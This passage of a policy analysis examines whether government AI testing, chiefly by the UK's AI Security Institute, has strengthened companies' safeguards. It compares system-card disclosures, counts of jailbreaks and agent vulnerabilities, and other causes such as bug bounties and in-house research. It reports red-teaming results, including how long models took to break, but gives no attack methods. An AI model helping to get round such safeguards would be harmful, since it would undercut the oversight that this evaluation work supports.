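One safeguard that does stay in a downloaded model is the removal of dangerous material from its training data. In October AISI reported that this had worked for developers of open-weight protein models and left the models' other abilities mostly intact, but that further training might undo it. These are specialised scientific models, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. When Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, this prevented only about a sixth of the model's gain in hacking ability.

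### What companies disclose about government tests

System cards could show how widely government testing reaches, but few studies have compared them. The most useful is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology grades nine AI companies. The grades partly reflect the institute's own views. One indicator, for example, is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The underlying comparison of outside testing is more factual, and covers each company's flagship model as of early June:

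| Company and model | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI and several private organisations |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three private organisations |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight private organisations |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified in the system card |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None, according to the company |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral | No public mention |

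Only two of the nine companies listed a government tester. More may have had one, because a company can leave a test out. Google DeepMind, for instance, had signed a new research agreement with AISI the previous December.

Companies disclosed more about the conditions of testing than about its results. OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access it gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks, and that testers could use versions of the model that refused fewer requests. AISI could publish its own findings on Opus 4.7 only after Anthropic had reviewed them and possibly removed some details. The institute found no company that mentioned an independent review of its own safety tests.

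An earlier edition of the comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), listed AISI and CAISI as having tested GPT-5's safeguards as well as its abilities. The index covers who the testers were, what access they had, whether the company paid them and whether they could publish, but not the changes that followed the tests.

Disclosure is even worse for AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that of 30 agents researchers examined, only four had their own system card and 23 came with no data from outside testing. At most seven could therefore have published results from a government test.

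Nobody seems to have counted how many system cards name a change that resulted from a government test. Someone could do this in a few weeks by reading every card from the leading developers. The count would be at least two, since OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both describe repairs after AISI's attacks. But it would measure companies' openness as much as the tests' influence, because a company that fixed ten flaws without disclosing it would score the same as one that ignored them.

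### Counting vulnerabilities

The British government prefers to cite the number of flaws AISI has found. In its review of 2025, AISI reported dozens of vulnerabilities from its work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from its study of AI agents with Gray Swan. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies addressed before release. In June he cited "tens of thousands" from the agent study.

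The 62,000 figure presumably refers to successful attacks, many of which would exploit the same weakness, whereas the dozens are problems that a developer could investigate one by one. Narayan's statement in March also needs qualifying, because OpenAI was still fixing one of AISI's jailbreaks when it published GPT-5's system card.

Neither number shows whether safeguards are improving. AISI might find more flaws because safeguards got worse, its testers got better, or a company gave it more access.

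AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). But the department's only performance indicator for making technology trustworthy is the share of adults who come across potentially harmful material online. DSIT could add an indicator for the share of AISI's serious findings that the institute has retested and confirmed as fixed, without revealing anything about individual companies or attacks.

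### Other explanations for stronger safeguards

The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims that AISI's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems". The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic support this, but safeguards could have improved for several other reasons.

The companies' own research is probably the main reason safeguards have improved. AISI itself attributes the progress to new safety training, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, to monitoring, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to greater efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic developed these training and monitoring methods themselves. Government testers contributed most directly to finding jailbreaks, and their findings helped the companies improve their monitoring. Testing improves safeguards only if the company fixes the problems found, so testers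 and companies share the credit for part of the improvement.

The companies' own rules may explain the timing. For example, OpenAI applied stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent under its Preparedness Framework. Rules like this would have led companies to strengthen biological safeguards first, even without AISI. But AISI also focused on biology in its work with OpenAI that summer, so the pattern is also consistent with AISI's influence.

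Developers can also learn about attacks from bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The Future of Life Institute says the three leading companies run such programmes, and that Meta has one that covers catastrophic risks. Bounties attract many more people than AISI employs, but the participants usually know less about the system than government testers do.

Legal pressure fits the timing of the improvements less well. The European Commission couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, although companies may have prepared early. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but only from 2028. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they link to chatbots. Those cases give companies a reason to protect vulnerable users, but do little to explain why filters for biology got better.

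Commercial pressure can strengthen or weaken safeguards. A company doesn't want its product to be used in a terrorist attack, but customers dislike a model that refuses harmless requests. Competition can also weaken safety commitments. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause.

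### Whether cooperative companies improved more

If government testing matters, companies that work closely with AISI and CAISI should have improved more than those that don't. The Future of Life Institute's overall grades seem to fit this, since Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second. But Google DeepMind, which listed no government tester, got the same C+ for risk assessment as they did. The grades also measure a company's practices rather than how hard its safeguards are to break, and one of the seven reviewers was AISI's founding research director.

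Even a perfect measure of safeguards would not establish whether government help had improved them. A company with plenty of money and a large safety team can build strong filters and also spend months working with outside testers. It might have had better safeguards than its competitors without any help from a government.

AISI has much better data but doesn't name the companies. One company's model took 30 minutes to break and another's took five hours. The first company may have rarely dealt with AISI, or both may have worked with it equally closely. Davies mentioned OpenAI and Anthropic as partners in the same talk, but didn't say which times were for their models.

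NIST names every company in its face recognition tests, and companies still take part. AISI has stronger reasons for secrecy, because developers might withhold unreleased models if a poor result could embarrass them, and a public ranking would show criminals which model to try first. AISI could instead publish one average time for companies it had tested repeatedly and another for companies it had tested once or not at all. But there are so few leading developers that readers might guess which companies were in each group.

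Another way to investigate is to compare companies that agreed to government testing at different times. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026, almost two years after Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to American government testing. Microsoft also began working with AISI on safeguards that month. If government testing helps, safeguards at the companies that joined late should start to catch up.

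xAI would be the most informative case, because Grok 4.20's weak result on AgentHarm left so much room for improvement. Researchers could run the same public test on Grok models from before and after the agreement, and on models from companies with no agreement, without needing any of AISI's confidential results. They would also have to find out what else had changed at xAI, since a larger safety team or a new filter of its own could produce the same improvement.
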